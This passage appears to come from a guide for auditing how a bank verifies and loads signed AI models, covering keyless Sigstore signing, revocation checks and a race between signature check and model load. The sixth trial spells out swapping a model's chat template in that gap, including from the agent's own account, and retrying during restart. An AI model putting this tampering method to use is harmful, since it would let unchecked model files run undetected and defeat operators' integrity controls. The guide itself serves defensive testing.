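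With keyless signing, the auditor should run the fourth trial with a different account at the same login provider. Otherwise the system might reject the signature because of its provider, without comparing the account. Signing through the public Sigstore service would leave a permanent public record of the test, so a private copy of Sigstore is preferable.

A bank that relies only on the signing tool should expect to fail the fifth trial, because an OMS signature doesn't show whether a version is still current. The auditor should repeat this trial on a newly installed server, which may not yet have the bank's list of withdrawn models.

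The sixth needs preparation, because the gap between check and load may last only seconds. The auditor can pause the start-up script after the check and try the swap from the agent's account, then from another program that shares the disk. The replacement template should make the model begin every reply with a harmless test word. If the word appears, the server has loaded an unchecked file. The auditor should then restore the genuine template, crash the model server and try the swap again as it restarts, since some systems check only when they first start.

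The bank should repeat the trials whenever it changes the signing tool, the loading service or the cluster's settings. Trials 1 to 4 are easy to automate and could run every day, as Mikhalev's tests do.
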